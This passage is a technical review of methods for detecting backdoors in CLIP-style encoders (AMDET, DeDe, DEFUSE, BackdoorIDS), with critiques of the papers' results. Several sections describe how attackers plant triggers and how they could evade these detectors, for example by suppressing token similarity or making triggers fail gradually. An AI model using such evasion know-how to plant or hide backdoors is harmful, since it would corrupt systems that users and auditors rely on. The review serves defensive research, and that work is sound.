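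Wang and colleagues also give a mathematical proposition. Let $\epsilon$ be the attention that goes to all other tokens, divided by the attention on the dominant token. The proposition assumes that:

- $\epsilon$ is small in every prompt, and smaller in triggered prompts than in ordinary ones
- the vectors contributed by the other tokens are large compared with the dominant token's in ordinary prompts, but of similar size in triggered ones.

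The paper concludes that an attention layer's outputs are more alike in triggered prompts than in ordinary ones. Their similarity is below 1 by an amount of order $\epsilon$ in ordinary prompts and $\epsilon^2$ in triggered ones. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, these gaps would be very roughly 0.1 and 0.01.

The result for ordinary prompts comes from Kim and colleagues, so even a clean encoder should make token outputs somewhat alike. The proposition explains a difference of degree between clean and triggered prompts, and most of that difference follows from its assumptions. It assumes that attention is more concentrated in triggered prompts, as the measurements show, but doesn't derive this from how the attacker trains the encoder. The assumption that $\epsilon$ is small is also doubtful for clean prompts. If the start token gets 20 times as much attention as each of ten other tokens, $\epsilon$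 is 0.5.

### Searching for a vector instead of a word

1. Collect about 4,000 unlabelled prompts.
2. Insert the same adjustable vector $v$ into each one, directly after the start token.
3. Run the prompts through the suspect encoder and a reference model.
4. Adjust $v$ to lower a loss with three terms.
5. Check three conditions on separate test prompts, and flag the encoder if all of them hold.
6. Pass the encoder as clean if the conditions still don't hold after two rounds through the prompts.

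Placing $v$ directly after the start token lets it influence every later token. A single vector can also substitute for a long trigger, since it only has to reproduce the trigger's effect.

Write $P$ for an ordinary prompt, $\hat{P}$ for the same prompt with $v$ inserted, $f$ for the suspect encoder and $g$ for the reference model. Averaged over the prompts, the search minimises

$$L(v) = -\text{Sim}(\hat{P}) + \lambda \cos\big(f(P), f(\hat{P})\big) + \gamma \cos\big(f(\hat{P}), g(\hat{P})\big)$$

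The first term rewards vectors that make the token outputs alike. The second rewards vectors that move the output away from that of the original prompt, as a trigger does when it replaces the prompt's meaning. The third rewards vectors that make the suspect's output differ from the reference's. This is meant to distinguish a planted trigger, which should affect only the suspect, from a weakness that a fine-tuned model has inherited from the original, which should affect both.

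Wang and colleagues give the weights $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ as 0.1 in one place and 1 in another. Their printed formula also sums the similarities of all token pairs instead of averaging them. For a ten-token prompt, that sum can reach 100, while neither of the other terms can exceed 1 before weighting. The published code is therefore a better source than the paper for how to balance the three terms when reimplementing AMDET.

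The search stops and flags the encoder when

- at least 99% of the test prompts have a token similarity above 0.8
- at least 95% have a negative cosine between their outputs with and without $v$
- at least 80% of the curvature values around $v$ are positive, a condition that filters out weaknesses nobody planted.

The printed algorithm repeats these checks throughout the search and stops the first time they all hold, so there are many chances to flag a clean encoder by mistake.

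The condition on negative cosines is stricter than it looks, because Liang and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of 0.51 between CLIP's text embeddings. A trigger that replaced a prompt's embedding with that of an ordinary caption would therefore usually leave a positive cosine between the two. Negative cosines might arise because the search pushes the embedding past the attacker's target, or because the comparison uses a different output of the encoder. An auditor can check whether the condition holds by testing it on an encoder with a known backdoor.

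A successful search gives the auditor a vector and the output it leads to. The auditor can load the vector into Stable Diffusion and look at the images to see what the attacker's target is. But the search doesn't reveal the trigger words, so the auditor can't use the vector to block them in users' prompts.

### Trigger-like vectors in OpenAI's own CLIP

Wang and colleagues also ran the search on OpenAI's original CLIP text encoder, which they regard as clean, and found a vector that behaves much like a trigger. When they loaded this vector into an image generator, the images were nearly identical regardless of the rest of the prompt. They call the vector a "natural backdoor feature" and compare it to the universal adversarial perturbations that work on clean image models.

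The vector may not endanger users, because people typing prompts can only enter real tokens, and Wang and colleagues don't show that any text has the same effect. But its existence means an auditor can't conclude that an encoder has a backdoor just from finding a vector with high token similarity.

To separate natural vectors from planted backdoors, AMDET examines how the loss changes around the solution:

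1. Choose two directions at right angles to each other, one of them the direction in which the loss falls fastest.
2. Compute the loss on a grid of points around $v$ in these two directions.
3. At each inner grid point, use the neighbouring values to estimate the matrix of second derivatives, called the Hessian.
4. Compute the matrix's two eigenvalues, which measure how the surface curves along its two main directions.
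5. Count the share of positive eigenvalues over the whole grid.

Both eigenvalues are positive at the bottom of a bowl, where the surface curves upwards in every direction, but only one is positive on a saddle, where it curves up one way and down the other. On a surface with only bowl-like and saddle-like points, 60% of the points must be bowl-like for the required 80% of eigenvalues to be positive. In the examples Wang and colleagues show, the backdoored model has a smooth, symmetrical bowl around the solution, while the clean model has a lopsided, irregular surface.

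*Detecting Backdoors in Vision-Language Encoders Without Labelled Data* argues that a backdoored encoder has a bowl because the attack optimised the trigger during training, whereas the vector found in a clean encoder need not be at a minimum. This explanation is not fully convincing, because the attacker trained the encoder's weights around the real trigger with a different loss, and the search found $v$ afterwards for both backdoored and clean encoders. If $v$ isn't at a minimum, it lies on a slope, but adding a slope to a surface leaves its second derivatives unchanged, so the filter can't detect the slope. The filter's success rates are better evidence that it works than this explanation is.

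| Required share of positive values | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 63.43% | 100% |
| 70% | 68.96% | 100% |
| 80% | 75.65% | 97.33% |
| 90% | 78.41% | 90.11% |

Precision is the share of flagged models that have a backdoor, and recall is the share of backdoored models that the scan flags. A stricter filter raises fewer false alarms but misses more backdoors. The accompanying text in the paper has this backwards. If half the models in this test were clean, the scan wrongly flagged about 58% of them at the loosest setting, 31% at the standard one and 25% at the strictest. The filter helps, but many natural vectors still pass it.

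### Results on 3,600 models

For the main experiment, Wang and colleagues trained 1,800 backdoored and 1,800 clean text encoders. The triggers were 1 to 15 tokens long. The target was a text for half of the backdoors and an image for the other half. The last column gives the average cosine similarity between the output the search recovered and the output of the real trigger.

| Encoder | Target | Precision | Recall | F1 | Similarity to real trigger's output |
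|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Text | 87.30% | 91.67% | 89.43% | 0.86 |
| CLIP | Image | 87.74% | 90.67% | 89.18% | 0.88 |
| LongCLIP | Text | 88.29% | 98.00% | 92.89% | 0.83 |
| LongCLIP | Image | 87.88% | 94.65% | 91.14% | 0.83 |
| SigLIP | Text | 100% | 79.67% | 88.68% | 0.51 |
| SigLIP | Image | 100% | 78.66% | 88.06% | 0.49 |

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, averages 89.90% over the six rows. A scanner that flagged every model would score 66.7%, because half of the models have a backdoor.

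The F1 scores are similar across the encoders, but the kinds of error differ. AMDET missed about a fifth of the backdoors in SigLIP but raised no false alarms there. It caught more than 90% of those in CLIP and LongCLIP but, judging by its precision, wrongly flagged about 13% of the clean models. That rate would be a serious problem if few of the encoders an auditor scans have a backdoor. The recovered output was also much less accurate on SigLIP. Wang and colleagues suspect that SigLIP's training spreads its embeddings more widely, which would make the target harder to find.

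A scan took about five and a half minutes on average on an RTX 4090, a graphics card that a small organisation can afford. On CLIP, recall stayed above 90% for every trigger length, which supports the idea of replacing the whole trigger with one vector. Recall was also above 92% whether the prompts were written for image generators, taken from image captions or written by ChatGPT. The recovered output was closest to the real one with the image-generator prompts, with a similarity of 0.89 compared with around 0.7 for the others, perhaps because image-generator prompts are longer and more detailed. When an encoder contained up to five separate one-token triggers, recall was only about 80%.

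The 1,800 clean models are a narrow sample, because all of them came from fine-tuning one of three base encoders on the same captions with the same batch size. A model fine-tuned on medical reports or on text in another language might trigger more false alarms, or fewer. The main results also don't compare AMDET with any earlier detector, so they don't show how much it improves on a simpler search.

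The backdoors are also uniform. Each trigger is a fixed piece of text that works in any prompt, and the attacker planted it by training directly on the loss. *Beyond Native Success* (Xiang, Yang and Jiang, 2026) describes a text-encoder backdoor that acts only on prompts about one chosen class, a case AMDET was not designed for.

### An attacker who suppresses token similarity

Wang and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows how AMDET works and adds a term to the training loss that penalizes high token similarity. They trained 75 backdoored models for each penalty weight.

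| Penalty weight | Attack success rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 97.45% |
| 0.5 | 99.00% | 96.00% |
| 1 | 97.50% | 97.14% |

The penalty made almost no difference to the scan. It also did the attacker little harm, unlike the clustering penalty that Feng and colleagues tested against DECREE, so it may have been too weak to change the encoder much. Wang and colleagues don't report how similar the token outputs of triggered prompts were afterwards, so the test doesn't show whether AMDET still works when an attacker has suppressed that similarity. Two of the recall figures are also impossible for exactly 75 models, since 73 detections would be 97.33%.

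A stronger attacker could adapt BadVision's way of evading DECREE. For text, the attacker would repeatedly search for vectors that make the token outputs alike and train the encoder to ignore those vectors, while preserving the real trigger's effect. The penalty test doesn't cover this attack because the penalty acts only on token similarity.

### What happens without a reference model

Wang and colleagues removed each term of the loss in turn, using CLIP.

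| Term removed | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.65% | 97.33% | 85.13% |
| Token similarity | 65.43% | 48.57% | 55.75% |
| Departure from the original output | 55.76% | 100% | 71.58% |
| Disagreement with the reference | 50.00% | 0% | 0% |

Even with all three terms, the F1 score is about four points below CLIP's score in the main results, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The precision of 50% in the last row must be a mistake, because a scan that catches no backdoored models has no correct alarms. Comparing the rows is still useful because some of the differences are so large. Removing the departure term, which Wang and colleagues describe as a minor aid to stability, brings F1 close to that of a scanner that flags everything.

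AMDET detects no backdoors without the reference model. The natural vectors in CLIP are a plausible explanation. A backdoored copy of CLIP probably inherits them, and without a reference the search may settle on one of them instead of the planted backdoor. The curvature filter would then reject that solution, and AMDET would wrongly classify the encoder as clean. The reference model makes the search less likely to settle on an inherited vector, because these vectors affect both models in much the same way.

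If the suspect encoder is a copy of CLIP, OpenAI's original can serve as the reference. Wang and colleagues also allow the reference to be an earlier version from the suspect's model family. If the reference contains the same backdoor, the disagreement term steers the search away from the trigger. When an encoder passes AMDET, it therefore means only that the scan found no backdoor that the reference lacks.

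An independently trained encoder can't directly replace the reference, because directions in its embedding space have different meanings. An auditor could first use ordinary prompts to fit a transformation between the two spaces, but Wang and colleagues didn't test this. Errors in the fit could also hide a backdoor or look like one.

Without any reference, the auditor can still search for short triggers by inserting each token of the vocabulary into a few dozen prompts, measuring the token similarity and checking whether attention moves from the start token to the inserted one. Because the search uses real tokens, it can't return a vector that nobody could type. There are too many possible longer triggers to test most of them, but the auditor can add a list of suspicious words and phrases.

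The scan by Wei and colleagues requires only clean sentences, which suggests that a label-free search doesn't always need a reference. It found 239 of 252 backdoors planted in 42 language models, and 11 of 12 in two backdoored models published by other researchers. But those backdoors tie each trigger to a fixed output vector in a pure language model, so the results don't show that the scan would work on CLIP's text encoder, where natural vectors compete with the planted one.

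## Flagging trigger inputs by rebuilding the image from its embedding

Methods such as DECREE, CLIP-Inspector and AMDET search an encoder for backdoors before anyone uses it, and each misses some. A defender can also check every image as it arrives, which is called input-level detection. Its advantage is that the attacker has to supply a working example of the trigger.

One way to check an image for a trigger is to rebuild it from its embedding and compare the result with the original. The embedding of a clean cat photograph holds enough information for a decoder, a network that turns embeddings back into images, to produce something like the cat. If the photograph carries a trigger whose target is an aeroplane, the encoder gives it an embedding like that of an aeroplane. The decoder then produces an aeroplane, which doesn't match the photograph. This check doesn't require anyone to label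 the photograph "cat", because it compares the rebuilt image with the photograph itself.

### The decoder in DeDe

*DeDe* (Hou, Li and Yao, 2024) gives the decoder a few small squares of the original image along with the embedding, because an embedding leaves out most of an image's detail. The decoder gets colours and textures from the squares and the subject from the embedding. Because the squares are few and chosen at random, they usually contain little or none of the trigger.

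1. Collect a shadow dataset of unlabelled images. It can be an unrelated public collection, or a sample of the encoder's own training data in which fewer than 1% of the images carry a trigger.
2. Embed the images with the suspect encoder, whose weights stay fixed.
3. Hide a random 90% of each image, and give the decoder the embedding and the squares that remain.
4. Train the decoder to make the rebuilt image as close as possible to the original, pixel by pixel.
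5. Set the threshold at 1.5 times the average training error.
6. For each new image, hide 99%, rebuild it, and flag it if the error exceeds the threshold.

Write $f'$ for the suspect encoder, $h$ for the decoder and $x_{\text{vis}}$ for the visible squares of image $x$. The error is the squared difference between the original and the rebuilt image:

$$\ell(x) = \lVert x - h(f'(x),\, x_{\text{vis}}) \rVert_2^2$$

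Hiding more of the image in step 6 makes the decoder rely on the embedding. A 224 × 224 image divides into 196 squares, each 16 pixels wide, and only about two stay visible. For the cat with the aeroplane trigger, the decoder receives an aeroplane's embedding and perhaps two squares of fur. Hou and colleagues expect it to draw either an aeroplane in the cat's colours or a meaningless picture, both of which differ from the photograph.

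In practice, the results are less clear-cut. For DRUPE, an attack that makes triggered embeddings look more like ordinary ones, the trigger pattern itself appeared in the rebuilt images. For a backdoored CLIP model, the rebuilt images lost pixels in a grid pattern but otherwise resembled the originals. The reconstruction error was still large enough to identify the triggered images.

The threshold in step 5 is questionable because it comes from training, where the decoder receives ten times as much of each image as it does in step 6. Errors will be larger in step 6 even for clean images, so some of them may exceed the threshold. The published detection rates don't show how often this happens. In the main test, half of the images carried a trigger, and for most attacks the detection and false-alarm rates add up to almost exactly 100%, as they would if the detector flagged exactly half of the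 images. A defender wouldn't know to flag half, so the AUROC is more informative here.

### Results on contrastive encoders and CLIP

Hou and colleagues tested DeDe on three attacks against small encoders trained by contrastive learning on images alone, and on two attacks against CLIP. They trained the decoder once on images from the dataset used to plant the backdoor, and once on STL-10. The main baseline, ASSET, trains a model with opposite goals on known clean images and on suspicious ones, so that images containing the trigger get a high loss. The table gives the AUROC.

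| Attack | Encoder | ASSET | DeDe, same dataset | DeDe, STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | ResNet-18 | 0.978 | 0.981 | 0.993 |
| DRUPE | ResNet-18 | 0.858 | 0.997 | 0.976 |
| CTRL | ResNet-18 | 0.799 | 0.912 | 0.911 |
| Poisoned captions | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.555 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| BadCLIP | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.773 | 0.925 | 0.798 |

Unlike DeDe, ASSET needs a set of clean images from the training data. Hou and colleagues also adapted DECREE, which was not designed to test single images, by measuring how closely each image resembled the recovered trigger. This gave an AUROC of about 0.35, which is worse than guessing.

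CTRL and BadCLIP are the hardest attacks for DeDe to detect. CTRL hides a faint trigger in the image's frequencies, and the embeddings of triggered images lie far from those of any ordinary image, in a region the decoder's training didn't cover. Hou and colleagues therefore added embeddings of random noise to the training data and hid only 75% of each image. These changes help against CTRL, but a defender who doesn't know the attack would have no reason to make them.

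Another possible cause of the BadCLIP result is that the encoder did not move the triggered images all the way to the target class, which would leave less of a mismatch for DeDe to detect. When Hou and colleagues trained a ten-class classifier on clean data using the BadCLIP encoder, the trigger succeeded on only 11.7% of images, barely above chance. It succeeded on 98.3% when 1% of the classifier's training data carried the trigger.

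False alarms become a problem when triggers are rare. In a further test where 1% of the images were triggered, DeDe caught 84% of BadCLIP's triggered images and wrongly flagged 19.4% of the clean ones. At these rates, 10,000 images would produce about 2,000 alarms, of which 84 would be real.

### Weaker results in other hands

Huang and colleagues also tested DeDe with STL-10 as the shadow dataset. It caught 89% of BadEncoder's triggered images, 70% of DRUPE's and 55% of BadCLIP's on a vision transformer, with false-alarm rates between 18% and 28%. Against BadVision on a LLaVA model, it flagged 7% of the triggered images but 30% of the clean ones, so an alarm made an image more likely to be clean. Huang and colleagues suggest that complex photographs are harder to rebuild. That could explain the false alarms, but not why DeDe flagged triggered photographs less often than clean ones.

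In *DEFUSE*, Chen, Gui and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the weakness to the visible squares, which let the decoder rebuild an image while largely ignoring its embedding. They tested triggers of different sizes on 32 × 32 pixel traffic-sign images. With a trigger of size 4, the rebuilt images closely resembled the originals and DeDe's AUROC fell to 0.824, although the trigger still succeeded on 96% of images. A larger trigger leaves less clean content in the visible squares, so the decoder must rely more on the embedding.

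### Why exact recovery fails

DEFUSE removes the visible squares and rebuilds the image from the embedding alone. Chen and colleagues justify the test with Bayes' rule, which is easiest to follow when written as odds. Let $x$ be the image and $z$ its embedding:

$$\frac{P(\text{triggered} \mid x, z)}{P(\text{clean} \mid x, z)} = \frac{P(x \mid \text{triggered}, z)}{P(x \mid \text{clean}, z)} \times \frac{P(\text{triggered} \mid z)}{P(\text{clean} \mid z)}$$

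The defender has no triggered examples from which to estimate $P(x \mid \text{triggered}, z)$, but can estimate $P(x \mid \text{clean}, z)$ with a model trained to generate clean images from their embeddings. If the other quantities stay roughly constant, a low $P(x \mid \text{clean}, z)$ means the image is probably triggered. For the cat image with an aeroplane's embedding, this value is tiny, because clean images with such embeddings show aeroplanes.

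Treating the last fraction as constant discards some evidence, since an embedding in the middle of a dense cluster may be suspicious whatever the image shows. But it also means the test doesn't depend on triggered embeddings looking unusual, which helps against attacks such as DRUPE.

Computing $P(x \mid \text{clean}, z)$ exactly would require the model to predict every pixel, and the embedding doesn't contain enough information for that. CLIP ViT-B/32 reduces the 150,528 colour values of a 224 × 224 image to 512 numbers. These preserve the subject but lose most of the layout and fine detail, so many different cat photographs fit the same embedding. Even a good reconstruction of the same cat would differ from the original in most of its pixels if the pose were different.

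DEFUSE therefore asks only whether the two images mean the same thing. To answer this, it embeds both with a second encoder, usually DINOv2, which learned from images without captions or labels. Chen and colleagues compared this with other ways of scoring the mismatch and report these AUROC values:

| Comparison | Poisoned captions | CTRL | BadEncoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance | 0.735 | 0.605 | 0.689 |
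| CLIP embeddings | 0.694 | 0.842 | 0.682 |
| Written descriptions, compared by CLIP | 0.958 | 0.831 | 0.890 |
| Embeddings from a classifier trained with labels | 0.981 | 0.885 | 0.822 |
| DINOv2 embeddings | 0.997 | 0.902 | 0.931 |

Pixel distance also depends heavily on how busy an image is. On 150,000 clean photographs, simple measures such as texture and contrast explained 50% of the variation in pixel distance but less than 7% of the variation in DINOv2 similarity. However, clean photographs with many objects, an unclear subject or distracting text tend to have low DINOv2 similarity, so they are likely to cause false alarms.

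### Drawing from an embedding with a diffusion model

A diffusion model generates an image by starting with random noise and removing a little of it at each step. In text-to-image models, a written prompt guides these steps. DEFUSE uses one such model, Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), but replaces the prompt with the suspect encoder's embedding.

A learned linear map $W$ turns the embedding $z$ into four vectors, or tokens, of the kind the model normally receives from a text encoder. During training, the program adds noise $\epsilon$ to a clean image to produce $x_t$, where $t$ is the stage of the process. The model $\epsilon_\theta$ then predicts the noise, and training reduces the error

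$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, zW) \rVert_2^2\right]$$

Training changes only $W$ and most of the cross-attention layers, through which the tokens influence the picture. The rest of SDXL stays as it was, so the model keeps its general ability to draw realistic images. To test an image $x$, DEFUSE draws $\hat{x}$ from its embedding and computes

$$s(x) = \cos\big(\phi(x), \phi(\hat{x})\big)$$

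where $\phi$ is the second encoder. It flags the image if $s$ is below a threshold, 0.1 by default.

For the cat photograph with the aeroplane trigger, the suspect encoder returns an aeroplane's embedding, $W$ turns it into four tokens, and SDXL draws an aeroplane. DINOv2 then receives the cat photograph and the aeroplane drawing. Their similarity should be close to zero, so DEFUSE flags the photograph. Without the trigger, SDXL would draw a cat, perhaps with a different colour and pose, but similar enough to the photograph to pass.

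The best threshold varies between datasets. Chen and colleagues found that it rises roughly linearly with the DINOv2 similarity on each dataset, and suggest estimating the threshold from a linear fit. The fit accounts for 67% of the variation, so the estimate is rough.

### How DEFUSE compares

Chen and colleagues tested seven attacks on ResNet-18 and CLIP ViT-B encoders. They report the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector. Random guessing would score about the share of images that are triggered, which appears to be about 0.5 here. DBCL, one of the baselines, flags images whose embeddings have an unusual density of neighbours.

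| Attack | DECREE | DBCL | DeDe | DEFUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSLBackdoor | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| CTRL | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.84 |
| BLTO (optimised trigger) | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| Poisoned captions | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.96 |
| BadEncoder | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| DRUPE | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| BadCLIP | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.90 |

DEFUSE matches or beats the other methods on every attack, though it only narrowly beats DBCL on DRUPE and ties with it on poisoned captions. Some of the inputs it misses may be harmless, because SSLBackdoor's trigger succeeded on only 51% of images and CTRL's on 64%. A trigger that doesn't move an image's embedding creates no mismatch for DEFUSE to detect.

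DeDe scored only 0.59 in Chen and colleagues' tests, although Hou and colleagues had reported perfect detection of poisoned captions. Chen and colleagues attribute the low score to larger images, saying that the original tests used 64 × 64 pixels and theirs used 224 × 224. But *DeDe* gives 224 × 224 as the image size for the CLIP tests, so resolution may not be the whole reason. Huang and colleagues' results lie between the two, which suggests that DeDe's performance depends a good deal on the data and setup.

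DEFUSE is also less effective when triggers are rare. In a test where 1% of the images had triggers, each method could remove at most 10% of the data, so random removal would remove about 10% of the triggered images.

| Attack | Caught by DeDe | Caught by DEFUSE |
|---|---|---|
| SSLBackdoor | 12.2% | 43.8% |
| BadEncoder | 15.9% | 39.4% |
| Poisoned captions | 16.0% | 92.6% |
| BadCLIP | 9.3% | 73.4% |

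Adding a classifier trained to recognise triggered images raised DEFUSE's figures above 99% for all four attacks. That step uses 10,000 clean images, which a company with its own photographs could reasonably supply, but which are harder to get for someone who can't be sure where their images came from.

### Unfamiliar images and the cost of a test

Chen and colleagues trained the diffusion model on everyday photographs from 900 ImageNet classes and then tested it on specialised images. This is a harder test than training DeDe on STL-10 and using it on the similar images of CIFAR-10. DEFUSE's AUROC was 0.90 for chest X-rays, 0.98 for skin lesions, and 0.96 and 0.95 for two sets of aerial photographs. On the X-rays, though, it wrongly flagged 17% of clean images, which a hospital would need a lot of time to review.

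Drawing an image takes many passes through SDXL. The default is 30 steps, though 20 were enough for the best results. Chen and colleagues report the number of steps but not how long they take. DeDe needs only one pass through a smaller decoder, which took between 0.02 and 1 second per image when Huang and colleagues measured it on an RTX 4090. If many images arrive, a defender could use DEFUSE only on those that a faster test flags.

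Both methods also require new training for each suspect encoder. Hou and colleagues needed about 72 minutes for 50,000 small images on the same type of graphics card. Hugging Face's *DEFUSE checkpoints* list 30,000 training steps for the final model, or about 1.9 million images at the batch size of 64 given in *DEFUSE*. For CLIP, the defender can skip this training by converting the image's embedding into a text embedding that SDXL can already use, but this lowers the AUROC from 0.95 to 0.86.

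### Could the decoder learn the backdoor?

If the shadow dataset contains triggered images, the decoder might learn to rebuild them correctly, and the mismatch would disappear. Chen and colleagues added as many as 30,000 triggered images, about 3.3% of the training set, and saw little effect on detection. They suggest that SDXL's earlier training on ordinary images keeps it from learning the false connection.

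There may be a simpler explanation. A set of 900,000 images from 900 classes has about 1,000 images per class. If 30,000 triggered images all landed near the embedding of an aeroplane, they would outnumber the real aeroplanes there by about 30 to one. The decoder could learn that this embedding goes with many different pictures, but it still couldn't tell from the embedding whether to draw a cat, a bridge or a ship, so a triggered cat would still fail the test in most cases. Real aeroplanes might fail it too, causing false alarms for that class.

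This protection depends on the trigger erasing the original subject from the embedding. If an attacker leaves a faint trace of the cat in the embedding, a decoder trained on enough triggered examples could learn to use it. Neither DeDe nor DEFUSE was tested against a backdoor designed to leave such a trace.

Chen and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the whole system and alters each triggered image to raise its similarity score. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 16/255, refining the changes over 20 steps. This lowered the AUROC to 0.78, and adding random noise to the images before the detection test raised it to 0.90. The experiment used only 50 images, and *DEFUSE* does not report how often the trigger still worked after the changes. This matters because an attacker who has to weaken the trigger to pass the detection test gains little.

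### Targets close in meaning to the input

A trigger that makes the encoder embed a cat as an aeroplane is easy to detect because the two have so little in common. If the target were a lynx, SDXL would generate a lynx, and DINOv2 might score it about as similar to the photograph as an imperfect image of the right cat. Lowering the similarity threshold to avoid false alarms would cause the method to miss more of these cases.

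A missed trigger is harmless if the image already shows the target, because the encoder still classifies it correctly. It can matter a great deal when classes look alike but have different consequences, such as two speed-limit signs or two kinds of skin lesion. The default targets in the tests of DEFUSE were a banana and a lorikeet (a brightly coloured parrot), and most ImageNet photographs look nothing like either. Chen and colleagues don't break down the misses by how close the input was to the target, so the results may be too optimistic for a narrow task. A defender can check this by measuring the DINOv2 similarity between clean photographs from easily confused classes. If many pairs score above the threshold, DEFUSE is likely to miss triggers that turn one class into the other.

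### Trusting the second encoder

DEFUSE also relies on the second encoder being clean. If DINOv2 had the same backdoor as the suspect encoder, it would give the photograph of the cat with the trigger an aeroplane's embedding. That would match the embedding of the aeroplane drawing, so DEFUSE would not flag the photograph. For this to happen, both the trigger and the target would have to be the same. If DINOv2 reacted to the same trigger but its target was a banana, the embeddings of the photograph and the drawing would still differ.

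Like a reference model, the second encoder should therefore have a different training history from the suspect. DINOv2 is a good choice for checking CLIP because its training used no captions, so poisoned captions can't have affected it. But attacks on image-only training exist, and DINOv2 can't independently check a copy of itself.

Using two additional encoders and flagging an image if either shows a mismatch would make a shared backdoor less dangerous. In Chen and colleagues' tests, every such combination had a lower AUROC than DINOv2 alone. But they converted each encoder's score to a yes-or-no result before combining the results, which itself tends to lower AUROC, so adding a second encoder may reduce AUROC less than their figures suggest.

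A defender with a trusted encoder might not need to rebuild the image. *The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares the suspect encoder's embedding with those from one or more trusted encoders. Since the encoders' embedding spaces differ, the method trains a small network on clean images to recognise whether the embeddings came from the same image. For the triggered cat, the suspect encoder's embedding is close to those of aeroplanes, while the trusted encoders' embeddings are close to those of cats, so the network should detect a mismatch.

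This avoids running a diffusion model, but it depends just as much on the trusted encoders being clean. The paper proves that matching and mismatched embeddings are distinguishable if the encoders share enough information about the images. However, the proof assumes that a mismatched embedding comes from another image chosen at random. An attacker can choose a target close to the input, so the guarantee doesn't cover the lynx example.

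## Flagging trigger inputs by masking, prompts and neighbour density

DeDe and DEFUSE need a decoder trained for each suspect encoder, but other methods can test images without a decoder. BackdoorIDS masks increasing portions of an image and tracks how its embedding changes. BDetCLIP compares the image with relevant and irrelevant texts. A density test measures how isolated an image's embedding is from others, mainly to find planted examples in training data.

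### Masking an image until the trigger fails

BackdoorIDS uses only the suspect encoder and the image itself. Huang and colleagues observed that a working trigger dominates the encoder's attention, so the rest of the picture hardly affects the embedding. If a photograph of a cat contains a trigger, masking more and more of the photograph changes the embedding little until the mask covers enough of the trigger to disable it. The embedding then jumps, because the encoder starts responding to what is left of the cat. The embedding of a clean photograph changes gradually, because each masked piece removes a little of the content.

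1. Divide the image into a 16 × 16 grid of 256 cells.
2. Hide the cells one by one in random order, saving a copy each time, until three-quarters are hidden.
3. Embed the original and all the copies.
4. Compute the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between the first five embeddings.
5. Multiply it by a fixed factor to get a radius, and cluster the whole sequence with that radius.
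6. Flag the image if the sequence forms more than one cluster.

Write $e_0, e_1, \ldots$ for the embeddings, $k$ for the number used in step 4, and $s$ for the factor in step 5. The radius is

$$\frac{s}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i \neq j}\big(1 - \cos(e_i, e_j)\big)$$

where $i$ and $j$ run over the first $k$ embeddings. The clustering algorithm, DBSCAN, links embeddings that have enough neighbours within the radius. A long chain of small steps therefore forms one cluster, while a gap wider than the radius splits the sequence.

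Suppose the first five embeddings of a clean image are 0.002 apart on average. Multiplying by a factor of 50 gives a radius of 0.1, which is large enough to link each embedding to the next as they drift. If a trigger keeps the embedding almost constant, the average distance might be 0.0001 and the radius only 0.005. A later jump of 0.3 would split the sequence in two.

Masking works without locating the trigger. A 10 × 10 pixel trigger on a 32 × 32 image covers 25 cells, and halfway through the sequence the mask has covered about half of them, along with half of the rest of the image. The jump occurs because the trigger keeps nearly its full effect as more of it is covered, then suddenly fails.

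### Detection rates and encoder calls

Huang and colleagues tested five backdoored encoders on sets in which 5% of the images carried a trigger. They measured the times on an RTX 4090 graphics card.

| Attack | Image encoder | Triggered images caught | Clean images flagged | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | ResNet-18 | 95.8% | 17.4% | 0.03 |
| DRUPE | ResNet-34 | 82.8% | 19.2% | 0.03 |
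| BadCLIP | CLIP ResNet-50 | 93.1% | 28.4% | 0.22 |
| BadCLIP | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 95.8% | 25.8% | 0.20 |
| BadVision | CLIP ViT-L in LLaVA-1.5 | 97.0% | 23.8% | 3.2 |

BackdoorIDS's detection rate stays high on both convolutional networks and transformers. By contrast, PatchProcessing, an older test that removes and shuffles pieces of an image to see whether its label changes, caught 83% of BadCLIP's triggered images on the transformer but only 63% on the ResNet. Some of BackdoorIDS's misses are harmless because the trigger fails. The DRUPE trigger worked on only 49% of the images BackdoorIDS missed, compared with 90% of those it caught.

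The false-alarm rate is a bigger problem. The BadCLIP test on ViT-B/32 had 2,500 triggered and 47,500 clean images, so BackdoorIDS raised about 2,400 correct alarms and 12,200 false ones. The decision rule, which counts cluster labels, may be part of the cause. Common implementations of DBSCAN give a separate label to points that belong to no cluster, so a single such embedding could be enough to flag a clean image.

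Each image takes about 193 encoder calls, one for the original and 192 for the masked copies. The encoder can process the copies in parallel, so the test still takes a fraction of a second on CLIP. An 8 × 8 grid needs only about 49 calls. On ViT-B/32, it lowered the false-alarm rate from 25.8% to 6.7%, but also lowered the detection rate from 95.8% to 86.4%. This looks like the better setting for most uses, since it cuts both false alarms and encoder calls by about three-quarters.

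Raising $k$ also helps. Huang and colleagues report that a large $k$ brought the false-alarm rate close to zero while keeping the detection rate well above those of older methods. But the best settings depend on the encoder. Huang and colleagues used a factor $s$ of 5 for the small ResNets and 50 for CLIP and LLaVA, whose embeddings of clean images change less in the first few steps. The method can in principle work from a single image, but tuning $s$ and $k$ requires some images known to be clean.

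The random order of the cells barely affects detection, and the rate on ViT-B/32 stayed between 95.0% and 96.5% over ten orders. Strong JPEG compression matters much more. The test stopped detecting BadCLIP's triggered images once the quality setting fell below 40. Missing a triggered image does no harm if compression has also disabled the trigger, which seems to have happened with BadEncoder at the lowest quality setting.

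BackdoorIDS depends on the trigger failing abruptly. An attacker could train the encoder to respond to a half-covered trigger with an embedding halfway between the target and the original image. The triggered image's embedding would then drift much as a clean image's does. Huang and colleagues did not test such an attack.

### Comparing an image with relevant and irrelevant texts

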